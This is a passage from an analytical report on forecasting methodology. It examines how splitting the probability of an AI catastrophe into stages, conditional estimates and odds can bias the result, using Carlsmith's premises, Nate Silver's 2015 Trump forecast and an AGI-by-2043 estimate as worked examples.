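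The bias can make a very large difference when evidence is scarce. Suppose someone knows nothing about a six-stage pathway and always splits probability equally among the options presented (the author's own illustration). Asked whether the catastrophe will happen, this person says 50%. Asked about the six stages in turn, they say 50% for each, which multiplies to the 1.6% of Soares's rule of thumb. Shown a list of the pathway's seven possible endings (it can stop at any of the six stages or run to the end), they give the catastrophe one seventh, or 14%.

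In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman recently repeated a set of experiments on this bias from 2003, this time with 603 Americans. About half the participants read questions in a yes-or-no form, such as whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week. The rest read questions in a form that brings a list of possibilities to mind, such as whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. Both forms describe the same event.

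| Event | Average answer, yes-or-no form | Average answer, list form | Equal share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 32% | 27% | 14% |
| One of seven teams wins a lacrosse title | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| One of thirty stocks rises the most | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| One of 100 applicants gets one of ten jobs | 60% | 48% | 10% |

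The evidence for an effect is clear for the two weather questions and the job question. For the lacrosse question it depends on the statistical test, and for the stock question there is none. The wording also didn't matter when participants chose between a certain $10 and a $50 bet on the same stock. The weekday question is the most informative because the yes-or-no form lowered the answer, which a pull toward 50% would explain but a general tendency for that form to raise probabilities would not. In the job question, where participants had also read a favourable recommendation letter, most of the effect seems to have come from the list form pulling answers toward 10%.

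If a ten-point difference is repeated across six stages, so that each gets 57% instead of 67%, the product drops from 9% to 3.4% (the author's own arithmetic).

The pull distorts direct estimates too, as the earlier illustration showed. The next table extends that illustration to more values of the true risk. The figures are the author's own.

| True risk | Direct estimate | Three stages | Six stages |
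|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 36% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 21% |

An estimate with n equal stages is exactly right when the true risk is 1 in 2ⁿ, because each stage then has a 50% chance. For any other risk, the pull toward 50% moves the estimate toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which gets smaller as stages are added. A six-stage estimate is therefore more accurate than a direct one when the risk is low and less accurate when it is high. In this example, the two estimates are wrong by the same factor when the true risk is about 14%.

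This makes it hard to settle the matter by choosing a method, because the analyst must already have a rough idea of the risk to know which estimate the pull has distorted more. An analyst can reasonably prefer the six-stage figure if they think catastrophe is unlikely, or the direct one if they think it is likely.

### How stage errors accumulate

Even unbiased stage probabilities contain random error, so the same person would give a slightly different figure on another day. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives the random error of a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its component judgments and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Splitting an estimate into stages can reduce or increase random error, depending on the components.

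For a chain of stages the arithmetic is short (the calculations here are the author's own). Suppose each stage figure has a typical error of s, as a fraction of the true figure, and the errors are independent and average zero. The typical error of a product of n stages is then:

error of the product = √((1 + s²)ⁿ − 1)

With errors of 20% on each of six stages, this gives 52%, while the common shortcut, 20% × √6, gives 49%. The average of many such products would still be right, because independent errors that average zero leave the expected product unchanged. But an analyst has only one product, and it is more likely to be too low than too high, since a few large overestimates balance many smaller underestimates. The median product is about 11% too low.

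Asking more people reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If that bias makes every stage figure 10% too low, the product of six stages is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of its true value.

The formula also shows how much easier the stage questions must be for splitting to reduce random error. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by 50%. A three-stage estimate has less random error only if the typical error per stage is below about 28%. The limit is 19% for six stages and 14% for twelve. If someone finds each stage about as hard to judge as the whole pathway, splitting adds random error.

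Very likely stages bring a further problem, because large errors on them are mostly underestimates. Probabilities stop at 100%, so an estimate for a stage whose true probability is 90% can be too high by at most 11%, but it can be too low by much more. Dividing a likely pathway finely produces many very likely stages.

Some kinds of splitting average errors instead of multiplying them. An analyst can estimate the probability of A by considering a related event B:

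P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this method in two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. They measured consistency by repeating the questionnaire, and accuracy with a quadratic rule, which penalises large errors disproportionately. The split estimates were more consistent and more accurate than direct ones. They attribute the gain to combining conditional probabilities, which reduces random error. For example, if B has a 50% chance and the two conditional estimates are each off by ten points independently, the combined estimate is typically off by about seven (this report's own arithmetic).

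That is good evidence for considering separate scenarios and weighting them. It is weaker evidence for a chain like Carlsmith's, which multiplies six probabilities and has no second branch to offset an error.

### Direct comparisons

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, tested splitting on quantities that can be looked up in an almanac. In one condition, people estimated each quantity directly by giving five points of a probability distribution, including a value that the true number had only a 1% chance of exceeding. In a second, they estimated components chosen by the experimenters, and in a third they chose the components themselves. Splitting made no significant difference to the accuracy of the middle estimates or to calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers. But direct estimates tended to be too low and split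 estimates too high, whoever had chosen the components.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six other problems. A catastrophe's probability is uncertain, but it is less clear that it counts as extreme, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and people disagree about whether this one is tiny or large.

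Neither study tested multiplying probabilities for yes-or-no events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for such tests and found weak evidence both for and against splitting. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few comparisons with control groups. The successes they describe mostly involved splitting a series of past figures into parts such as trend and seasonal variation. They also warn that splitting may reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when making many judgments tires people.

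Researchers have since run larger tests with language models. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave 100 forecasting questions to four models from 2024, using a plain prompt and 37 variations. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The "Event Decomposition" prompt worsened the score by 0.007, which could easily be due to chance. The average forecast was 46.0% with that prompt and 45.3% with the plain one. Splitting therefore didn't generally lower the probabilities, although the test doesn't establish whether the models multiplied probabilities together.

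*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with newer models. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used that material to answer the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. The version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the questions, which is suggestive but short of the usual 95% standard.

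The gain came entirely from calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. The version with subquestions also used extra research, some of it done two days later, so splitting may not have caused the gain. Gemini 3 Pro used the subquestion forecasts as background and did not multiply them. The result supports thinking about the parts before judging the whole, which an analyst can do without accepting the product of their probabilities as the answer.

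A fair test would give both versions the same research and time, and compare a multiplied answer with a direct one. The forum post proposes that four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each of 70 forecasts, choosing the method at random. That test would probably be too small. Judging by the variation in Bosse and colleagues' results, even 70 questions answered both ways would reliably detect only Brier score differences of about 0.03 or more (the author's rough calculation). Bosse and colleagues found a gap of about that size between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

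### What carries over to catastrophes

Researchers can check who was right on almanac questions and short-term forecasts, and they can ask hundreds of them so that luck matters less. They can do neither for a catastrophe that ends human control, and a good record on questions that resolve within three months may not carry over to a question about 2070.

The experiments are still relevant to how people form the numbers. Partition dependence should, if anything, be stronger for AI catastrophes than for familiar subjects, because Fox and Clemen found that it weakens with knowledge, and little is known about AI catastrophes. Their results for decision analysts also suggest that expertise in probability may not remove it. But the experiments don't show how large the bias is in AI risk estimates. A ten-point shift in a guess about next week's weather doesn't justify adding ten points to the probability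 of each of Carlsmith's premises, particularly since he spent far longer on them than a survey participant spends on a question.

The stages of an AI pathway also depend on one another more than typical almanac components do. If alignment is harder than the analyst thinks, the estimates for several stages may all be too low. The 52% figure for random error assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't apply in that case.

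### Choosing an estimate

An analyst should trust the estimate whose stages best match the available evidence, such as base rates (records of how often similar events have happened) or regular feedback on past judgments. Nobody has a base rate for permanent disempowerment by AI, so evidence of this kind doesn't favor the direct estimate. But there are records of how governments responded to industrial accidents, unsafe drugs and financial crises, and these bear at least loosely on whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to effective restrictions. That is a reason to make the government response a separate stage. There is much less reason to divide the difficulty of alignment into four stages if the analyst would judge all four from the same general impression.

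If the three-stage and six-stage estimates differ mainly in the final step, from deployment to catastrophe, the analyst can examine that step and keep the rest, rather than choose one whole version over the other. Finding a misread question or a figure rounded down from 98% is a good reason to correct an estimate, but disliking the total is not.

When no such reason appears, the analyst should report the range and say which split produced each end, for example 4% with six stages and 12% with three. A single figure of 8% would hide the disagreement. Both estimates may share an error, so the true risk may lie outside the range, and the range should not be read as a confidence interval. It still lets a reader see whether the disagreement affects a decision. A precaution worth taking at a 1% risk is worth taking at either end, but whether to take one that makes sense only above 10% depends on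 which split is right.

Averaging the two figures helps only if their errors are in opposite directions and of similar size. In the illustration above, a true risk of 15% would lead to a direct estimate of 25.5% and a six-stage estimate of 8.3%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 14.5%, very close to the true risk. With a true risk of 5%, the estimates are 18.5% and 3.6%, and their geometric mean is 8.2%, so the six-stage estimate alone would have been closer (author's arithmetic).

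## Asking for explicitly conditional probabilities

A stage-based estimate is correct only if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. An analyst can write that condition into the question. For example, the analyst can replace "How likely are governments to lose control of AI systems?" with "Suppose AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. How likely are governments to lose control of them?" This change takes little effort and prevents the crudest form of weak conditioning, in which somebody multiplies unconditional probabilities without noticing. It may help much less with people who understand the question but still revise their estimates too little.

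### How far the later figures should move

Suppose, as an example constructed for this report, that a pathway has six stages and the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening in a favourable world and a 30% chance in an unfavourable one, and the stages are independent within each world. An analyst who judges each stage by itself should estimate 60%, the average of the two, and multiplying the six estimates gives 4.7%. But the probability that all six stages happen is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%.

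| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier stages | Conditional probability of the stage | Probability of all stages so far | Product of unconditional figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 6 | over 99% | 90% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

Each stage that happens is evidence that the world is favourable. After two stages the analyst should be 90% sure of it, so the third figure should already be close to its ceiling. Many people would expect the evidence in this example to build up more slowly.

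An analyst who starts each figure at 60% and moves it only halfway to the correct value gets 60%, 68%, 72%, 74%, 75% and 75%. The product is 12%, less than half the correct answer, even though the figures look properly conditioned because every one after the first has risen noticeably from 60%.

Conditioning matters more when the two worlds differ more. If they gave each stage 65% and 55%, the average would still be 60%, but the correct joint probability would be 5.2%, barely above the 4.7% from multiplying the averages. A critic therefore needs some reason to think that the stages share a strong common cause before blaming a low estimate on weak conditioning.

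### The same gap in multi-step AI agents

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of dependence where repeated trials are possible. They studied agents built on large language models, which complete tasks in many steps, such as searching, running a tool and reading the result. A developer who knows each step's success rate may be tempted to multiply the rates to estimate how often the whole task succeeds.

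They use a coin to show why multiplying the steps' success rates can give the wrong answer even when every rate is right. If two steps both succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

For longer tasks they derive the size of the gap at each step. Let p be the overall chance that a step succeeds, q its chance of succeeding when no earlier step has failed, R the chance of getting that far without a failure, and ρ the correlation between the step's success and a clean run up to that point. Then:

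q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so the same correlation produces a wider gap later in the chain. In the two-worlds example, ρ is about 0.38 at the second stage and 0.39 at the sixth, but the gap between the conditional and unconditional probabilities doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points (the author's own calculation).

Lin and colleagues' clearest measurements come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models they tested there, a step was more likely to succeed when every earlier step had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the separate success rates gave a lower figure than the actual rate of runs without a failure. A second experiment, with chains of linked questions, gave a much weaker result. Only one of its four conditions showed a positive correlation, the interval around it barely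 excluded zero, and they did not correct for testing four conditions. They report stronger dependence in ALFWorld, where later steps directly use earlier actions and observations.

The stages of an AI catastrophe also build on one another, so an error in the same direction is plausible there, but the size of the error doesn't carry over. The derivation assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task, which isn't true of agents that can retry. It also concerns actual success rates, not the confidence that an agent reports. Reported confidence can itself be wrong, and in the experiments it did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step's position in the task.

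Even with repeated trials, data on the later stages are scarce. At the success rates in the two-worlds example, only about 296 of every 1,000 runs would reach the sixth stage without a failure. Analysts of AI risk have no runs to count, so they must do all the conditioning in their heads.

### Why people may revise too little

Forecasters who are asked to suppose that something unexpected has happened should also revise the beliefs that made it unexpected. Imagine an analyst who expects technology to change gradually. She therefore expects that engineers will have time to fix alignment problems, and that governments will have time to respond if the engineers fail. If she is asked to suppose that the engineers failed, she should trust her belief in gradual change less, and so be less confident that governments will have time to respond. It is much easier to change the one fact and leave the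 belief alone, because the belief doesn't appear in the question and she may not know how much of her forecast depends on it.

The surprise should also make her trust rival views more. People often estimate the probability of a catastrophe because somebody else thinks it is likely, so each stage that happens is also evidence for that person's view. Suppose her own view gives every stage of a six-stage path 50%, a rival view gives every stage 90%, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival view is right. Before any stage has happened, her estimate for the whole path should be 6.7%, compared with 1.6% on her own view. Her probability that the rival view is right should rise to 54% after four stages have happened and 68% after five (the figures are the author's own illustration).

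This revision is awkward even for someone who accepts the arithmetic. Learning that a rival forecasts well gives her a reason to defer to the rival, but it doesn't teach her how the rival thinks, and she may not know what the rival would say about the next stage. She also has to put less trust in arguments she still finds convincing, because of events she has only imagined.

The analyst should come to trust rivals more only if they gave the earlier stages higher probabilities than she did. If she and a rival both gave 90% to the first four stages and disagreed about the fifth, the occurrence of the first four gives her no reason to favor either forecast of the fifth. The argument is therefore strongest for a chain whose early stages the analyst considered unlikely, and it doesn't justify raising every later figure.

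Psychologists have studied how people form conditional judgments, mostly on simpler questions. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition-edit-count*, found that people typically divide the situation into possibilities they treat as interchangeable, eliminate those the new information excludes, and count the rest. The Monty Hall puzzle shows how this goes wrong. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it. Most people conclude that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, but the unpicked door has a two-thirds chance.

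Applied to the two worlds above, striking out and counting would produce no revision at all. The first stage can happen in either world, so its happening strikes out neither. Two worlds remain, the analyst treats them as equally likely, and the second stage gets 60% again. Correct conditioning requires reweighting possibilities that are all still open, and this shortcut skips that step. (The application to stage-based estimates is the author's own inference. Fox and Levav did not test it.)

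*On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) reports a more encouraging result. Participants briefly saw scenes made up of simple forms and estimated several probabilities. Their direct estimates of conditional probability were more accurate than those calculated by dividing their estimate for both events by their estimate for the condition. This is a reason to ask for conditional probabilities directly instead of deriving them from other answers. But the participants had just seen the frequencies they were judging, whereas no one has observed cases in which an AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage.

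### Nate Silver's six stages

Analysts can test a chain of conditional probabilities once some of its stages have happened. The product of the remaining probabilities is then a forecast they made in advance, which they can compare with what informed people now believe.

In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to at most 1.6% overall. Gizmodo lists a 2% forecast by Silver from a podcast on 5 August. By late March 2016, as Arbital recounts, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

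The test does not depend on how the race ended. Trump's victory alone would prove little, because a 2% forecast is sometimes right even when the event happens. The gap in March concerns the narrower claim that if Trump got through four stages, he would still probably fail at one of the last two. According to Arbital, Silver most likely went wrong in that claim, and the low initial figure may not have been a mistake.

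The sixth stage complicates the comparison because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a convention fight. Removing the sixth stage would raise the implied figure from 25% to 50%, which is still well short of 75%. So the missing route could explain a good part of the gap but not all of it.

A stronger objection is that traders in March knew far more than that four stages had passed. They had seen the polls, the delegate count and the rivals dropping out. Silver's figures were conditional only on Trump getting that far, with no details about how. A forecaster can condition perfectly on that and still revise sharply after learning how he got there.

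The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how far the bare fact of passing four stages could have moved the forecast. If somebody in August 2015 had held Silver's view but allowed a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate with a 90% chance at each stage, their forecast for the last two stages should have reached 55% once he had passed the first four. Extra news would then have had to account only for the rise from 55% to 75%, so it would need to be about 2.4 times as likely if Trump goes on to win as if he loses. Without any allowance for the rival view, news would have had to account for the whole rise from 25%, and would need to be nine times as likely (the author's own arithmetic). Because the 10% is invented, this can't show how the real gap divides, but it does show that a fairly small allowance for being wrong would have closed more than half of it.

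Some of the information reflected in market prices was also foreseeable. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the Republican nomination rules to favor him, and that by early February his nomination was "near-inevitable". Before anybody votes, a forecaster can look up how a party awards delegates. In August, someone who seriously imagined Trump still leading after four stages could have worked out that the rules would then help him.

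Silver may not have felt bound by his August figures. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him, about six months before he declared that Trump would win, putting the chance above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent". That range is too wide to show whether he still held to his six-stage estimate. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had "basically got the Republican race wrong". His forecast remains the best-documented example of weak conditioning in a chain of stages, but it is only one example, and critics chose it because it had failed.

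### A conditional estimate of 0.4%

Unlike Silver, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) spelled out a condition for each stage in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. To estimate the probability that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less, they multiplied ten factors, each of which they described as conditional on the ones before it.

| Factor, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
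|---|---|---|
| Researchers find algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively scales up chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
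| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

They knew that a framework like theirs risks the multiple-stage fallacy, and they explained at some length, partly in an appendix, why they thought their analysis avoided it. In the discussion under their post, they also said that their unconditional forecast for chip production would be much lower than 46%, because progress in AI would speed up investment in chips. This is evidence that they had conditioned, and so that the wording had at least some effect. But they did not say how much lower the unconditional forecast would be, so a reader can't tell whether they moved the figure far enough.

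A commenter argued that the estimates were not truly conditional, pointing to the last factor, the risk of a severe depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this risk at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and described it as conditional on a world on track for transformative AGI. But 10% was also their base rate. The commenter thought a severe depression should be much less likely than the historical record suggests if AI already does a large share of human work. The commenter made a similar complaint about chip production and concluded that people find it hard to imagine a conditional world without anchoring on the present one.

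Their reply was partly right. They could condition only on the first AGI's predecessors, such as narrower AI or a human-level system too expensive to use widely, because an AGI that needs an enormous amount of computing power to train can't help build the factories that supply it. This limits how far the chip figure should rise. The reply is less helpful for depressions, because those predecessors would also contribute to the economy for years before 2043.

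War raises the same problem. Much of the worry about a war over Taiwan comes from the island's central place in today's chip industry. If manufacturers have already expanded chip production massively, a war there should delay AI less. When a critic pointed this out, the forecasters accepted that they might have anchored too much on where chips are made today, even though they knew about weak conditioning and had taken explicit precautions against it.

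Other critics doubted that the factors were stages at all. A commenter whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders address as Paul compared their method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. The sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only about 3% of the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. Paul answered that this made no difference, and he was right about his example. The five quantities are independent, so each conditional probability is still 50% and the product is still about 3%, even though the sum can be above average without all five being above average. Conditional wording can correct the probability given for a stage, but it doesn't make that stage necessary for the outcome.

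Paul was also unsure what the derailment figures meant. They replied that 70% was the chance that war would not delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. Paul thought this made war a consideration that lengthens the expected wait for AGI, and that the list should then include considerations that shorten it.

The wording of the condition also matters. If the first five factors have literally come true by 2043, nothing can have derailed them, and the last five factors should be 100%. The estimate makes sense only if the condition is "these things would have happened without any disruption", which is how they later explained it. That condition is harder to imagine, because it places the world on track for AGI but leaves open how far along it is. They argued that AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period, leaving little slack for delays from a war or a pandemic.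 Somebody who expects AGI earlier should give the same disruptions much less weight.

The technical factors affect the total most. Better algorithms would make AI cheaper to run, help engineers design robots and attract money for chips, so all five could depend on a common trend. If the second to fifth factors were each 80% once the algorithms exist, the total would be 9% instead of 0.4% (the author's own arithmetic). The 80% is arbitrary, and nobody has shown that the lower figures are wrong. But a disagreement about dependence between four factors can change the total more than twentyfold, and labelling the figures "conditional" does not settle that disagreement.

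The same chain could be tested before 2043. Once the first three factors have come true, the remaining seven imply a 10% chance of transformative AGI by the deadline. Paul thought the third factor alone already seemed to imply the conclusion. If AI that can do a person's work for less than $25 an hour arrives well before 2043, the two views will lead to very different forecasts, and what happens next will be evidence for one over the other.

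### Carlsmith's premises as they come true

Carlsmith wrote each premise with its condition attached, so his 2021 figures can be tested in the same way. His first two premises are that it is feasible to build the systems he describes and that there are strong incentives to do so. If both are true, the remaining four figures multiply to 9.9%. His 2021 estimate of 5% therefore committed him to about 10% if both premises turned out to be true, unless he had learned something else in the meantime.

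Evidence from 2026 supports part of the first premise and much of the second. Lin and colleagues describe deployed language models that increasingly plan, call tools, keep a memory and work over long horizons, often with other agents. In the 120 papers they surveyed, work on agents is almost absent before 2024 and grows rapidly into 2026. Planning is one of the three properties in Carlsmith's definition, and this growth suggests that people see a strong reason to build such systems. The survey is about measuring uncertainty, and it doesn't establish the other two properties, superhuman ability and an understanding of power. An analyst who gave the first premise 90% and the second 95%, and kept the 2021 figures for the rest, would get 8.4% (the author's own illustration).

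Carlsmith's later statements don't show whether he conditioned too weakly in 2021, because they don't include a new set of six figures. He raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. If he still gave the first two premises 52% together, the product of the last four must have roughly doubled, to more than 19%. But if he had become nearly certain of the first two, his old figures for the other four would have given a total of almost 10%.

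Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence, because hardly anybody thought the first two premises unlikely. Carlsmith gave them 52% together, Soares gave them 85%, and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 multiply to 72%. Both premises coming true is only 1.6 times as likely on Soares's view as on Carlsmith's, whereas passing four stages in the Trump example was more than ten times as likely on the 90% view as on the 50% view. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% and Soares gave it at least 90%, so it will be more informative if researchers can ever agree on whether it has come true, but how hard it is to make AI safe is much harder to observe than the result of a primary.

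### Better ways to ask

Calling a probability "conditional" does little to ensure that people revise their estimates, so an analyst may want a question format that makes them do so. The simplest addition is to ask for the probability of each later stage twice, once assuming that the earlier stages have occurred and once without that assumption. If the two figures are the same, the person either sees no connection between the stages or has forgotten to condition, and the analyst can ask a follow-up question to find out which. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could have answered some of their critics by publishing both figures for chip production.

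Writing out the assumed world goes further. The analyst lists two or three explanations of how the earlier stages could have happened, decides how likely each explanation is *after* those stages have happened, and estimates the next stage separately for each. In an example with the author's own figures, an analyst starts, before any disaster, with a 20% chance that AI systems will be far more capable than expected and an 80% chance that they will be limited. Very capable systems would have a 90% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage and, having done so, a 70% chance of disempowering humanity. For limited systems, the chances are 30% and 10%.

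The damage is evidence of very capable systems and raises their probability from 20% to 43%, which makes the chance of disempowerment after the damage 36%. Without this reweighting, the figure would be 20% × 70% + 80% × 10%, or 22%. The written list makes the reweighting visible, while people who strike out and count would miss it.

In experiments by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, business students gave better answers when they judged separate cases and combined them, which is some indirect support for this aid. But the aid can also mislead, because a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is, as the imagined invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's policy experts. Anyone who writes out a world in which the next stage seems inevitable should therefore also write out one in which it fails.

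Some analysts may do better if they start with the later stage. Somebody who has just called a trillion dollars of damage unlikely may go on thinking of it as unlikely when asked to assume it. Asking "If this damage happened, what would follow?" before asking for its probability avoids that, though whether it improves the answers is a matter for experiment. The order can also provide a check, because the probability that both A and B happen is the same in either direction:

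P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B)

In the two-worlds example, the probability of any two stages both happening is 60% × 75% = 45%, whichever comes first. Suppose an analyst instead gives 65% for the later stage given the earlier one, but 75% for the earlier given the later. She then gets totals of 39% and 45% for the same pair of events. Working backward from the outcome may be easier for stages that it almost requires. Carlsmith's figures give a 26% chance of damage followed by disempowerment, assuming his first three premises. An analyst who accepts that 26%, and who thinks 95% of disempowerments would follow such damage, should put disempowerment by any path at 27% on the same assumption. If she first put it at 40%, she should recheck at least one of the figures.

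In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional question trees, experts choose nearer-term questions whose answers would change their view of a distant outcome, and they estimate the outcome's probability under each answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 10% chance of a specific warning event by 2030, and says that the event would raise her catastrophe estimate to 20%. Her estimate if the event does not happen must be about 3.3%, because 10% × 20% + 90% × 3.3% ≈ 5%. If she says that its absence would leave her at 5%, her answers imply an overall probability of 6.5%, not 5%, so she has to revise at least one of them.

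Unlike a chain, a tree includes the branch where the event fails to happen, so it doesn't treat the event as necessary. It also provides a dated record of how far the forecaster expected her estimate to move. If the warning event happens and she then says 40% instead of the 20% she predicted, she may have conditioned too weakly, or she may be responding to details she could not have known in advance, as the betting markets may have been in March 2016. She can try to tell which by writing down her estimate when she knows only that the event happened, before she reads any details. If that estimate is already close to 40%, she had conditioned too weakly. With enough questions of this kind, she could measure how much she usually under-adjusts and correct for it in stages that are still hypothetical.

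## Working in odds

In odds, a 75% chance is 3 to 1, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, with no upper or lower limit. An analyst can use odds to state how likely a stage is, to combine stages, to update on evidence without listing any stages, or to correct figures that are too close to 50%. Advice to "work in odds" could mean any of these, and they achieve quite different things.

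### Stating near-certain stages

On the percentage scale, 95% and 99% look almost the same. In odds they are 19 to 1 and 99 to 1, which makes it clear that a stage at 95% fails five times as often as one at 99%. Twelve stages at 95% each give an overall probability of 54%, compared with 89% at 99% each. People who round their estimates can also use round odds that fall between 95% and 100%, such as 30 to 1 or 50 to 1.

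Ordinary forecasting practice does little to teach the difference between probabilities close to 100%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, notes that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024. In a chain of sixty stages, making the same change at every stage raises the product from 74% to 94% (this report's calculation).

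Odds are a sensible format for likely stages. But they only give an analyst more figures to choose from, which doesn't help if the evidence can't distinguish 19 to 1 from 99 to 1. An analyst who worries about sounding overconfident may also be as reluctant to write "99 to 1" as "99%".

### Combining stages

Multiplying the odds of each stage does not give the odds that all the stages happen. Six stages at 90% have odds of 9 to 1 each, which multiply to 531,441 to 1, a near certainty, but the chance that all six happen is only 53%. Applied to Carlsmith's six figures, the same mistake would give odds of about 116 to 1 in favour of catastrophe instead of a 5% risk.

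The correct rule follows from the chain rule. Let a be the odds against a stage, (1 − p)/p, so that p = 1/(1 + a). The probability of the whole chain is the product of these fractions, and the odds against the chain are one divided by that probability, minus one:

odds against the chain = (1 + a₁) × (1 + a₂) × … × (1 + aₙ) − 1

For Carlsmith's figures the odds against are 0.54 for each 65%, 0.25 for the 80%, 1.5 for each 40% and 0.05 for the 95%. Then:

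1.54 × 1.25 × 2.5 × 1.54 × 2.5 × 1.05 − 1 ≈ 18.5

Odds of 18.5 to 1 against are equivalent to a probability of 5.1%, the same as before. The formula restates the chain rule in terms of odds, so each figure still has to be conditional on the earlier stages.

Working in odds gives a shortcut when every stage is very likely, because the total odds against are then roughly the sum of the odds against each stage. Six stages, each with odds of 99 to 1 in favor, have total odds against of about 6 to 99. The shortcut fails badly for Carlsmith's stages, where the sum is 4.4 to 1, which is much too low.

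### Starting from prior odds

Odds do multiply when the figures describe separate pieces of evidence about one claim. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 19 on an AI catastrophe, or 5%. An AI system then fails a safety test. She thinks this failure is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so her odds become 3 to 19, or 14%. A government then passes a strong law. She thinks this is half as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so her odds fall to 3 to 38, or 7%.

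This method has no stages to multiply, but ignoring dependence can still cause errors by counting the same evidence more than once. If five failed tests each double her odds, her estimate rises from 5% to 63%. If one flaw in training caused all five failures, they amount to little more than a single test, and her estimate should be nearer 10%. She has to condition each likelihood ratio after the first on the earlier evidence, which takes the same mental work as conditioning each stage of a chain on the stages before it. Neglecting a common cause usually makes a chain's product too low, but here it pushes the estimate too far in whichever direction the evidence points.

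The starting odds can be double-counted too. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions for multiplying two people's odds. Both reports must be calibrated, both people must start from the same prior, and their evidence must be independent given the outcome. Even then, multiplying the odds works only if the prior was 50%. For any other prior, the product must be divided by the prior odds once. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about adding log-odds.

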